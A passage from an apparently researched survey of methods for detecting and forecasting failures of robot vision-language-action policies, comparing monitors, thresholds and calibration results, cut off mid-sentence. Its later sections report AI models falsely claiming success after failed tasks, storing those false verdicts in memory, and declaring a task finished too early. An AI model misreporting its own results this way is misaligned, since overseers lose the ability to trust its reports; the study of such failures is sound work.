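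Gu and colleagues also recorded π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 tasks. The MLP ranked attempts better than the other methods they tried, and its alarms came at sensible moments, such as after the arm froze or an object slipped from the gripper. But when Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reanalysed these recordings, the AUROC on held-out tasks was only 0.64 for the MLP and 0.57 for the LSTM.

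### A threshold that changes during the attempt

A fixed alarm threshold suits these scores badly. Even in successful attempts, the score may rise during a delicate grasp and fall once the cup is secure, and the MLP's total never falls at all. Gu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time, using a form of conformal prediction for whole curves. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, describe the calculation in detail. It uses only successful attempts:

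1. From 30% of the attempts, calculate the average score μ_t at each step and a spread σ_t, which is the largest deviation from that average once outlying attempts are left out.
2. For each remaining attempt, find the largest value of (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t at any step.
3. Choose a cut-off h from these values, using the conformal rule for the false-alarm rate α that the owner will accept.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score reaches μ_t + h · σ_t.

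Suppose h is 1.5. If the scores of successful attempts average 0.2 with a spread of 0.1 while the arm approaches the cup, the threshold is 0.35. If they average 0.3 with a spread of 0.2 during the grasp, the threshold is 0.60. A score of 0.5 would trigger an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp.

α limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a successful attempt, because each attempt contributes only its largest value. A 5% chance at each step would cause far more false alarms, since an attempt can have hundreds of steps.

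Park and colleagues compared this changing threshold with a constant one, also set by conformal prediction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. With their own failure scores for π0 on unseen LIBERO tasks, the changing threshold raised balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.89. With OpenVLA, both thresholds gave 0.83.

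The false-alarm guarantee is only approximate on an unseen task, because the engineer has to set the threshold from successes at familiar tasks and the new task may have different timing. For example, a robot that normally grasps after three seconds could trigger a false alarm on a task that calls for a grasp after one second.

### Temporal-difference calibration

SAFE's scores rank attempts, but its training does not aim for a calibrated probability at each moment. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set out to learn one. They begin by extending the Brier score to estimates that change over time:

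BS(t) = average of (f(h_t) − Y)² over all attempts.

Here h_t is everything recorded up to step t, f(h_t) is the success estimate at that step, and Y is the final outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the estimates at three successive steps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and the robot then fails, the attempt contributes squared errors of 0.36, 0.25 and 0.04 to the averages for those steps.

Like the ordinary Brier score, this score is lowest on average when the robot reports its true chance of success, meaning the chance given h_t if the same policy carries on. In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the average reward the policy will collect from a given point onwards. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, as in SayCan's training, this average is the chance of success, so the best estimate is the policy's value function. A more skilful policy would have a higher value in the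 same situation.

This result lets engineers borrow a standard way of learning value functions, temporal-difference training. Direct training pulls every estimate in an attempt towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference training pulls each estimate towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome. For the failed attempt above, the targets are:

| Step | Estimate | Target in direct training | Target in temporal-difference training |
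|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the cup began to slip between steps 2 and 3. Direct training treats the estimate at step 1 as badly wrong, although the arm was still approaching the cup normally. Successful attempts with a similar start will raise that estimate again, but this takes a lot of data. Temporal-difference training barely changes the estimate at step 1 and makes its largest correction at step 2, just before the slip.

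The target of 0.5 for step 1 also draws on other attempts that passed through a similar situation, so it depends less on luck than a single attempt's outcome does. But early in training, the estimates for later steps are wrong, which makes the targets for earlier steps wrong too. To keep training stable, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues take the targets from a copy of the network that they update only occasionally.

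### What temporal-difference training improved

For OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO tasks, the average action probability predicted success with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. A recurrent network given the sequence of action probabilities reached 0.73. The same network reached 0.72 with direct training, so the training method made little difference, and almost all of the improvement came from learning from recorded outcomes.

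The probabilities evidently contain information that a plain average loses. One reason, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues suggest, is that if demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, a policy that imitates them will be unsure about the gripper at moments when its position does not matter. Learning which kinds of uncertainty go with failure requires a record of successes and failures.

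The next table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks for recurrent networks with each kind of input. The first four rows come from simulation and the last two from real arms.

| Policy and setting | Probabilities, direct | Probabilities, temporal-difference | Activations, direct | Activations, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
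| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | – | – | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Temporal-difference training helped most consistently when the network received action probabilities. With activations as input, it raised the AUROC in three settings and lowered it in three. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used an MLP that receives only the current step, temporal-difference training lowered the AUROC in all six settings. On the WidowX arm, SAFE's original MLP reached an AUROC of 0.83, higher than any temporal-difference version.

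On unseen tasks, the new training improved the Brier score in 15 of the 17 comparisons, but the AUROC in only 8. It mainly made the estimates more accurate as probabilities, and often did little to improve their ranking. The direct versions also used a logarithmic penalty and the temporal-difference versions a squared one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the penalty.

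The results on the Franka arm were weak by either measure. Half of the recorded attempts at each task succeeded, and always predicting a 50% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.25. The best temporal-difference version scored 0.215 on unseen tasks, while SAFE's LSTM scored 0.288, worse than always predicting 50%.

A predictor also did not work on a different robot and setting. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained one on OpenVLA in LIBERO and applied it to OpenVLA on the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and its Brier score was 0.413. A new arm will therefore probably require new recorded attempts.

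Within one setting, the estimates can help choose movements as well as trigger alarms. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had OpenVLA propose ten movements at each step, simulated the immediate result of each, and chose the one with the highest success estimate. On three unseen LIBERO tasks, this raised the success rate by 13 percentage points to 55%. A real robot would need a good model of its surroundings to do the same.

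### Hide-and-Seek: finding when failure starts

Giving a whole attempt one label takes little work but is misleading. If the robot picks up the cup properly and then drops it at the table, SAFE's training still treats the good grasp as part of a failure. Park and colleagues designed Hide-and-Seek to find when the failure starts without extra labels.

The network's training uses two penalties. One applies unless the highest score in a failed attempt exceeds the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. It does not matter when the peak occurs, so the network can give low scores to the good grasp. The other penalty treats the sharpest rise in a failed attempt's score as the start of the failure, and applies unless the average score after that point exceeds the average before it.

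Suppose the scores in a failed attempt are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.3. With a margin of 1, the first penalty is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. The failed attempt's average score rises most sharply at the third step, from 0.1 over the first two steps to 0.75 over the last two. This rise of 0.65 exceeds the second penalty's margin of 0.2, so that penalty is zero.

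To check the timing, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video. For OpenVLA, the marked start came 40% of the way through an attempt on average, and the score rose most sharply at 42%. On unseen LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly before the marked start on average, by 2% of the attempt's length for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. The alarms from SAFE's MLP for OpenVLA came after the marked start, by 27% of the attempt's length. These figures exclude failures that the monitors missed.

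The table compares the balanced accuracy of Hide-and-Seek and SAFE's MLP on new attempts at the training tasks and on unseen tasks. VLABench is another set of simulated tasks, and the last two rows come from a real xArm 6.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek, training tasks | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | SAFE, training tasks | SAFE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.775 |
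| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.801 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.856 | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.992 | 0.797 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.784 | 0.878 |

Hide-and-Seek held up well on new tasks except on VLABench, where its score fell 14 points and was barely higher than that of a nearest-cases lookup (0.704). The new tasks used the same robot and policy as the training tasks, so these results don't show how well the method would work with a new gripper or a moved camera.

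### SAFECAST: adding distractors and rewordings

A kitchen can also change while the task stays the same. To prepare SAFE for this, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, put irrelevant objects on the table or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again. They added the results to the data used to train the network and set the threshold. In simulation, using both kinds of alteration helped more than using either alone.

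They then tested the monitor in changed conditions. The real-robot tests included clutter, different lighting, new objects, new tasks and altered starting positions. Their main measures were an area under the curve that they calculated from nine alarm thresholds, which is not comparable with the AUROCs above, and the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that were correct and R the share of failures that triggered an alarm. The table gives the average F1 over the nine thresholds, along with the F1 of a monitor that raises an alarm on every attempt.

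| Policy and setting | Alarm on every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra attempts helped in every setting, but with π0 on the real arm, SAFECAST still had a lower F1 score than an alarm that is always on. Such an alarm scores well when failures are common, because F1 doesn't count the successes a monitor correctly leaves alone. Even so, SAFECAST's low score means that it missed many failures or raised many false alarms. One reason may be that Rajaprakash and colleagues had only 23 successful attempts for setting π0's threshold.

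SAFECAST prepares a monitor only for changes that someone has thought of, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it may still fail under others. They also acknowledge that it does not restore the conformal guarantee, because the altered attempts are not a random sample of what the robot will encounter. SAFECAST can still reduce the need for real recordings. A network trained on simulated attempts, with a threshold set from altered attempts on the real arm, detected failures better than one that used only the smaller set of real data.

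### ReAP: forecasting the result of a movement

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and SAFECAST judge an attempt from what the VLA has calculated so far. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. A second network predicts what the first network's summary of the scene would be after the movement the policy has just proposed. ReAP scores the predicted summary in the same way as the current one and raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. If the gripper is about to close beside the cup's handle, the alarm could come before it closes.

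Liu and colleagues' main measure gives higher scores for earlier alarms. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure counts as 1 − t/T instead of 1, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the length of the attempt. A monitor that caught every failure halfway through and never raised a false alarm would score 0.75. ReAP scored highest in all four simulated settings. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, it scored 0.70, while the best of the other methods, SAFE's MLP, scored 0.62.

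Much of ReAP's lead came from detecting failures earlier. In the same setting, another monitor, FIPER, had a higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.77), but it detected failures an average of 81% of the way through a failed attempt, compared with 33% for ReAP. On a real robot, ReAP scored highest at stacking plates and picking up cubes, while SAFE's MLP did slightly better at folding cloth. Each of these comparisons used only 40 attempts.

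The forecast depends on the proposed movement. When Liu and colleagues replaced that movement with one from another attempt at the same task, the forecasting network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The forecast covers only ten steps for most policies and one step for OpenVLA, so it cannot simulate the whole trip from the shelf to the table.

ReAP's behaviour under distribution shift is less clear than that of the other two monitors. Its main tests used new attempts at familiar tasks, and Liu and colleagues say transfer may depend on the range of tasks and failures in the training data. ReAP learns from camera images, so moving the camera could affect both of its networks.

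### Monitors that need fewer labelled failures

Failures are hard to collect, but some monitors need few or none. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based model first on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on a small set of attempts in which people had marked the current phase, any failure and the moment of completion. With 52 labelled attempts at four tasks, the model identified the phase correctly 93% of the time.

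Failures were harder to detect. Ajith and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. RoboMonitor scored 46% with 52 labelled attempts and 72% with 100, while its accuracy on phases hardly changed. Every attempt has phases to learn from, but only some contain a failure. With 52 attempts, Robometer, another model given the same labels, scored higher (59%). All four tasks were in the training data, so the test does not cover new tasks.

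A monitor can miss many failures even when all its alarms are correct. In one test in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which studies VLAs fine-tuned for particular tasks, the monitor raised no false alarms but detected only 52% of the failures.

In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used only successful demonstrations to train a weighted sum of π0.5's activations to estimate how much of a task remains. The labels need no human judgement, because a demonstration that is 30% complete has 70% left. During an attempt, a monitor compares this estimate with the time that successful attempts usually take. If successful attempts average 100 steps, about 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 70% would mean the robot is well behind, and a large enough delay triggers an alarm.

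This simple comparison had an AUROC of 0.79 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. It is well suited to detecting failures in which the robot gets stuck or has to start again. But a robot that carries the wrong cup to the table on schedule may not appear to be behind, and a slow but successful attempt may trigger a false alarm.

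## Estimating confidence from unfamiliarity when failures are scarce

The better a robot gets, the longer it takes to record enough failures to train a monitor. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a towel 50 times in familiar conditions. It succeeded 96% of the time, leaving two failures to learn from. At that rate, it would take about 750 attempts to collect 30 failures, the number collected for each real task in SAFE. Failures can also damage the robot or its surroundings, and no collection of them is complete. One simulated policy for putting a square nut on a peg failed in at least six ways: the nut slipped out early or late, landed on the peg at various tilts, or never left the table. A monitor trained on some of these failures may miss the others.

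Successes are easier to come by, because developers train most policies on successful demonstrations. A monitor can learn what success looks like and treat anything unfamiliar as a warning. This assumes that an attempt that looks like past successes is likelier to succeed. Huang and colleagues state the assumption for two situations, a and b, at the same stage of the same task:

if m(a) ≥ m(b), then P(success | a) ≥ P(success | b),

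where m measures how common similar situations are in successful attempts. Their reason is that a policy trained by imitation has had the most practice in the situations that demonstrations contain most often. That makes the assumption plausible on average, but individual cases can break it.

### When familiarity misleads

If no past success included a lemon, leaving one next to the cup makes the scene unfamiliar, even though the arm can reach the cup as easily as before. Xu and colleagues tested a similar change by giving a green towel to a spill-wiping robot that had trained with white and grey ones. One policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 attempts. But when they kept the alarm thresholds from familiar conditions, most of the scores did worse in changed scenes like this, and some raised an alarm on nearly every successful attempt. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the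 alarms may have reflected poor movement as well as the new towel.

The opposite error occurs when a scene looks familiar but something is wrong. If the gripper's pads are worn, every image may match past successes until the cup slides out. A camera does not measure friction, so a score based on images can rise only once the cup slips, leaving the gripper empty at a stage where it normally holds a cup. In the simulated nut task, the score jumped when the nut slipped. A jump at that point is useful for stopping the robot, but it comes too late to save a glass cup. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch sensors to detect failures sooner.

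### FAIL-Detect: learning what successes look like

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, has two stages. First, a program trained only on successful demonstrations reduces the latest observations, and in some versions the planned movements, to one number. Second, the engineer uses the policy's successful attempts to set a threshold that changes over time, with the same kind of conformal calculation that SAFE uses. Xu and colleagues aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of successful attempts.

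They compared nine scores. For the most consistent one, a network learns to turn observations from demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. The score is the squared length of the result:

score = ‖O + f(O)‖².

Here O is the list of numbers describing the observation, and f(O) is the change that the network predicts would turn O into noise. If O is (2, 1) and the network predicts (−1.8, −1.1), their sum is (0.2, −0.1) and the score is 0.05. For an unfamiliar observation of (5, −3), the network might predict (−2, 1), which gives a sum of (3, −2) and a score of 13.

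The policies in these tests each performed a single task and were not VLAs. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but both figures use whichever score did best in each condition, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance would probably get lower accuracy. The network-based score took 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task. STAC, an earlier method that compares 256 proposed movements at each step, took 1.45 seconds.

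On the real robot, Xu and colleagues improved accuracy in changed scenes by setting a separate threshold for each scene, based on successes in that scene. With this method, the owner would have to record new successes with the green towel before trusting the monitor with it.

### FIPER: requiring two warnings

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor designed to ignore harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are also scattered. If a new object, such as a lemon, makes the scene unfamiliar but the policy keeps proposing the same grasp, FIPER does not raise an alarm.

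FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of meaningless numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful attempts. Its error is larger on observations unlike those it was trained on, so FIPER uses that error as the unfamiliarity score.

To measure scatter, the software has the policy generate a batch of possible movements from the same observation. It then divides space into cells and calculates the entropy of the hand positions at each future step. If four of eight movements pass a bottle on the left and four on the right, and each group falls into one cell, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If all eight fall into different cells, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. Variance could instead rank the first case as more scattered, because the left and right routes are far apart even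 when both work.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, again with single-task policies. Requiring both warnings made a large difference:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores above their thresholds | 91% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Either score above its threshold | 100% | 5% | 0.53 |

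When FIPER needed both warnings to raise an alarm, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the available time. Accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. The researchers chose the threshold type and time-window length based on results from these same tasks. FIPER may therefore do worse on other tasks, as its late alarms in Liu and colleagues' test suggest.

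False alarms on 35% of successes are also far above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues aimed for. Their conformal guarantee does not cover the type of threshold that performed best. A threshold that it does cover raised false alarms on 16% of successes, but it caught only 72% of failures, and caught them later. The 16% is still above the target, probably because the tests included changed scenes and the guarantee applies only to familiar ones. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% also requires at least 19 past successes, and FIPER had 10 for each real task.

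### VLAConf: counting similar examples with coin flips

An owner who wants to know the chance that the robot will fetch the cup needs more than an alarm. VLAConf, the method that Huang and colleagues proposed, turns unfamiliarity into a success estimate in four steps:

1. At each step, the software combines the VLA's activations with the position of the hand and the opening of the gripper.
2. A small network estimates how many similar situations the successful demonstrations contain. It also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and suspicious after it.
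3. The software takes the average or the maximum of the scores so far.
4. A two-number correction turns the result into a probability.

The second step uses a coin-flip network, which Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris introduced in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The network has to predict random labels. Each training example gets a label of +1 or −1, as if by the toss of a coin, and the network tries to reproduce it. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its label, and the square of its output is 1. If similar situations occur n times with different labels, the best the network can do is predict their average, which tends towards zero as n grows. The expected square of that average is

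E[((c₁ + … + cₙ) / n)²] = n / n² = 1/n,

because each label multiplied by itself gives 1, and the products of different labels cancel out on average. For n = 4, there are 16 equally likely sets of labels. The average is 1 or −1 in two of them, 0.5 or −0.5 in eight, and 0 in six, so the mean square is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.25) / 16 = 0.25. After 100 similar examples it is 0.01.

A single coin flip per example would give a noisy count, so VLAConf uses 64 and adds up the squares. In practice no two camera images are identical, so the count depends on which situations the network treats as similar. If a situation has no similar examples, the formula gives no value, and the output depends on how the network generalises.

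The last step is Platt scaling, which Zollo and Zemel also applied to action probabilities. Here it might convert a combined score of 0.01 into a 94% chance of success and a score of 0.25 into 12%. Fitting its two parameters requires failures as well as successes, but not many. Huang and colleagues used 50 labelled attempts per task set for π0.5, which succeeded about 91% of the time, so typically only four or five attempts would be failures.

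### How well VLAConf's estimates matched results

Before the robot first moved, VLAConf's confidence estimates were about as good as always predicting each task set's success rate. Its Brier score averaged 0.161 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.082 for π0.5 across three LIBERO task sets, compared with 0.163 and 0.079 for that constant prediction.

Halfway through an attempt, the scores improved to 0.107 and 0.067. In a separate comparison on π0.5, VLAConf ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.88, while a linear predictor trained on the same labelled attempts reached 0.73. Part of this lead may come from differences in how long attempts lasted. As in Zollo and Zemel's tests, the halfway point usually came later in failed attempts, which tend to continue until time runs out. Few demonstrations may reach such late steps, so a late step can look unfamiliar whatever the robot is doing. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal,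 the Brier score was 0.007 with the step number and 0.097 without it. The step number also has a legitimate use, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from failed attempts lasting longer.

The same caution applies to their tests under distribution shift, which used versions of LIBERO with altered objects, layouts, cameras and lighting. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 50% on one version and 34% on the other, yet VLAConf's Brier scores halfway through an attempt were 0.045 and 0.033, compared with 0.165 and 0.175 for averaging over reworded instructions (lower is better). The researchers fitted a new correction for each altered task set, so a robot's owner would need new labelled attempts to do the same.

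VLAConf's probabilities can be badly wrong when conditions shift. For example, under what the benchmark calls semantic changes, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, and VLAConf's Brier score of 0.034 equalled the failure rate, which is the score it would get by reporting 100% every time. Its logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, was more than six times as bad as the score from always reporting 96.6%.

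On a real Franka arm, VLAConf's estimates were less accurate than a constant on all three tasks:

| Task | Successes | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, constant success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant has an advantage because it uses the success rate of the same attempts. VLAConf may still have ranked the attempts usefully, but Huang and colleagues did not report an AUROC for the real arm.

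### Handing doubtful attempts to an expert

Ranking attempts by risk can be useful even if the estimated probabilities are poor, for instance when an expert has time to help with only a few attempts. Huang and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated attempts by π0.5. In the attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest, a better policy took over once, briefly, before π0.5 resumed control.

Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of attempts. Help in the riskiest 10% raised this to 94.7%, a gain of 18 successes from 30 interventions, while help in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. Intervening more often than in the riskiest 10% gave lower success rates, 92.0% with help in 30% of attempts and 92.3% with help in all of them. The interruptions may have spoiled some attempts that were going well, although differences of two or three points could be due to chance. A simple rule that called the expert at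 a fixed time reached 94.0% with help in 27% of attempts.

These results show what the ranking could achieve under favourable conditions, because the researchers recorded complete attempts without help, ranked them by each attempt's highest risk score, and only then chose which to assist. A robot in a kitchen could not determine during a grasp whether the current attempt would end up among the riskiest 10%, so it would need a threshold set in advance.

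### Velocity-field disagreement

Another way to look for missing knowledge is to train two copies of a VLA and see where they disagree. The method suits VLAs that use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement. During training, the software draws a straight line from a random starting point x₀ to a demonstrated movement x₁ and picks a point along it:

xₛ = (1 − s) · x₀ + s · x₁, with s between 0 and 1.

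The network learns to predict the velocity at that point, x₁ − x₀. Its predictions for all points form a velocity field. To produce a movement, the VLA starts from new noise and follows the field in small steps. If the noise is −1 and the demonstrated movement is 3, the velocity is 4, and ten steps of 0.4 lead from the noise to the movement. If demonstrators sometimes passed a bottle on the left and sometimes on the right, the starting noise determines which way the arm goes.

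Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time. The data push both copies towards the same velocities in familiar situations but do little to constrain them in unfamiliar ones, where they tend to differ. If both copies have learned that left and right are equally good, they still agree, so the method distinguishes having several good options from not knowing what to do.

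The disagreement score adds up the squared differences between the two velocities v₁ and v₂ along the path from noise to movement:

score = ∫₀¹ [s / (1 − s)] · E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds.

The weight s / (1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences count most when the movement is nearly complete. Römer and colleagues prove that, for exact velocity fields, this integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The software approximates the integral with a few steps and a small batch of noise samples.

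The score predicted fairly well which tasks a policy would fail more often. Across the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, success rates were lower where disagreement at the start was higher, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies. These correlations compare whole tasks, so they do not show that the score could predict, before an attempt at a given task began, whether that attempt would fail. The initial training data included only three of the ten tasks, so the score may partly have reflected which tasks were new.

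Velocity-field disagreement had an average balanced accuracy of 72% as a monitor, compared with 64% for FAIL-Detect's network-based score. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm on 81% of successful attempts, compared with 58% for FAIL-Detect's score and 54% for FIPER's unfamiliarity score used by itself. Its balanced accuracy therefore implies that it caught only about 63% of failures. On the real arm, where the researchers had put fruit or a pan in the background, its balanced accuracy was 73% over 152 attempts.

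The second model also takes time to run, adding 89 milliseconds to the 170 that the policy needed for each stretch of movement. Using four models raised accuracy on the real arm to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. A faster version replaced the second model with a copy of the policy with slightly randomised weights. It added 29 milliseconds and reached 68%, though the researchers chose the amount of noise by trying many settings.

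Other researchers look for signs of uncertainty in a single model. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the paths a flow-matching model follows from noise to movement are almost straight when the next action is clear, and that their curvature appears to carry information about uncertainty. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures whether nearby paths converge, which indicates lower uncertainty.

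An owner can also use disagreement to find where more training would help. Römer and colleagues used it to choose which tasks and starting positions an expert should demonstrate next. After 150 demonstrations, the average score on three real tasks was 47%, compared with 39% for the next-best way of choosing. Scores included partial credit for completed stages.

### What each score means and requires

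Only VLAConf outputs a probability. The other scores rank situations by how worrying they look, and a threshold turns the scores into alarms. An engineer could fit a correction to these scores too, but would need labelled failures.

| Method | Output | Recorded attempts by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Ranking score and alarm | About 100 to 1,000 successes per simulated task; up to 30 per real task |
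| FIPER | Two ranking scores and an alarm | 50 successes per simulated task; 10 per real task |
| VLAConf | Success estimate | About 50 successes and failures per task set for π0.5 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Ranking score and alarm | 20 successes per simulated task; 10 per real task |

VLAConf and velocity-field disagreement also use demonstrations, which a policy's developers usually already have. All four need far fewer failures than predictors such as SAFE, but an owner still has to record some to estimate how many the monitor will miss. Collecting successes also takes work, because a robot that succeeds half the time needs about 20 attempts to produce ten successes, and someone has to check which attempts succeeded.

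## Checking whether an attempt succeeded and learning from the result

To check its success estimates, a robot needs a record of which attempts succeeded. In the studies above, a simulator or a person usually supplied that record, but a robot working alone in a kitchen would have to make its own. Suppose it tries to fetch the cup 100 times, succeeds 60 times and mistakes half of its 40 failures for successes. Its record shows 80 successes. If it learns from this record to report an 80% chance, its estimates will match the record but be 20 percentage points too high. More attempts won't help, because the robot will still mistake half of its failures for successes.

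### Believed and actual success

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had four language models control a simulated robot, an arm on a mobile base, in a home with a kitchen and a living room. The models received text descriptions instead of images and acted by calling functions such as "Grab" and "Place". To end the task, a model called another function and reported whether it had succeeded. The researchers took this report as the model's belief about its success, and determined whether it had actually succeeded by checking where the objects were in the simulator.

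The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on the shelves of a cupboard. If that worked, the second was to swap the mug and the cube. The robot could hold only one object at a time, so the model had to find a temporary place for the other.

| Model | Attempts at placing | Succeeded | Attempts at swapping | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
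| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

For each model, Shaji and colleagues drew a confusion matrix, a grid that counts believed successes and failures against actual ones. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3.1 all reported success after failed attempts. DeepSeek reported success every time, including after all of its roughly 75 failures at swapping.

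Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so the experiment could not show whether it would have recognised a failure. It also made few attempts, and a model that fails at swapping 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row.

The functions read the objects' positions directly from the simulator and told the model when a grasp or placement had failed, so poor vision can't explain the false reports. The researchers ran compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which may have made them worse, but they used GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own service. In some failures, a model treated the task as already finished and refused to start it.

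The false reports also entered the robot's memory, because the software stored each report under the model's own verdict for the model to look up during similar tasks. As the memory grew to three attempts, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek succeeded slightly more often. Qwen got slightly better at placing but slightly worse at swapping, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused the decline. They suggest that a person or a separate model should check each result before the robot stores it.

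### Stopping before the task is done

Newer models also stop too early. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models on Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases that includes 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks. At the end of each task, a separate program checks whether every required condition holds, regardless of what the model declares.

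In eight tasks from HumanCLAW-Bench, where earlier models had often declared arrival too soon, a humanoid had to find a seat and sit down. None of the ten models succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm of the seat and gave the command to sit in seven of the eight, and Astra did so in five. In one task, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model each gave the command, declared that the humanoid was seated and stopped, although both attempts failed the success check. They seem to have treated giving the command as proof that the humanoid had sat down.

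A robot can move precisely and still fail at its task. In a task with a small ball, the DeepSeek model brought the gripper within 2.8 mm of the intended position, but four later checks showed that the gripper was not holding the ball. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed its grasp before moving on and completed the task. A program can also run without errors and achieve nothing. In 65 of 100 attempts at sequences of five goals, the models wrote code that failed to run. They got code running again in 62 of these attempts but completed the whole sequence in only three.

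Checking the result helps if it leads to a different action. Two models had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. Both first placed it in an object called "Bathtub", which satisfied one of the task's three conditions. The DeepSeek model stopped there, while Gemini 3.8 Flash moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and satisfied all three. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often each model stops too early.

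Asking a model to review its answers can also make them worse. When Qwen-27B reviewed its answers to 18 spatial questions, it corrected one wrong answer and made two correct ones wrong. When it was also shown an enlarged part of the image, it corrected two and made four wrong. In both reviews, it changed a correct answer about which side of a girl faced a car from "back" to "left". The net losses are small enough to be due to chance, and the questions were about pictures rather than the model's own attempts. Still, a robot that reviews its record might add errors as well as remove them.

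### False completion in vision-language-action models

A VLA usually gives no verdict at the end of an attempt, but its movements can show that it is acting as if a step were complete. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, call this false completion. They define it as

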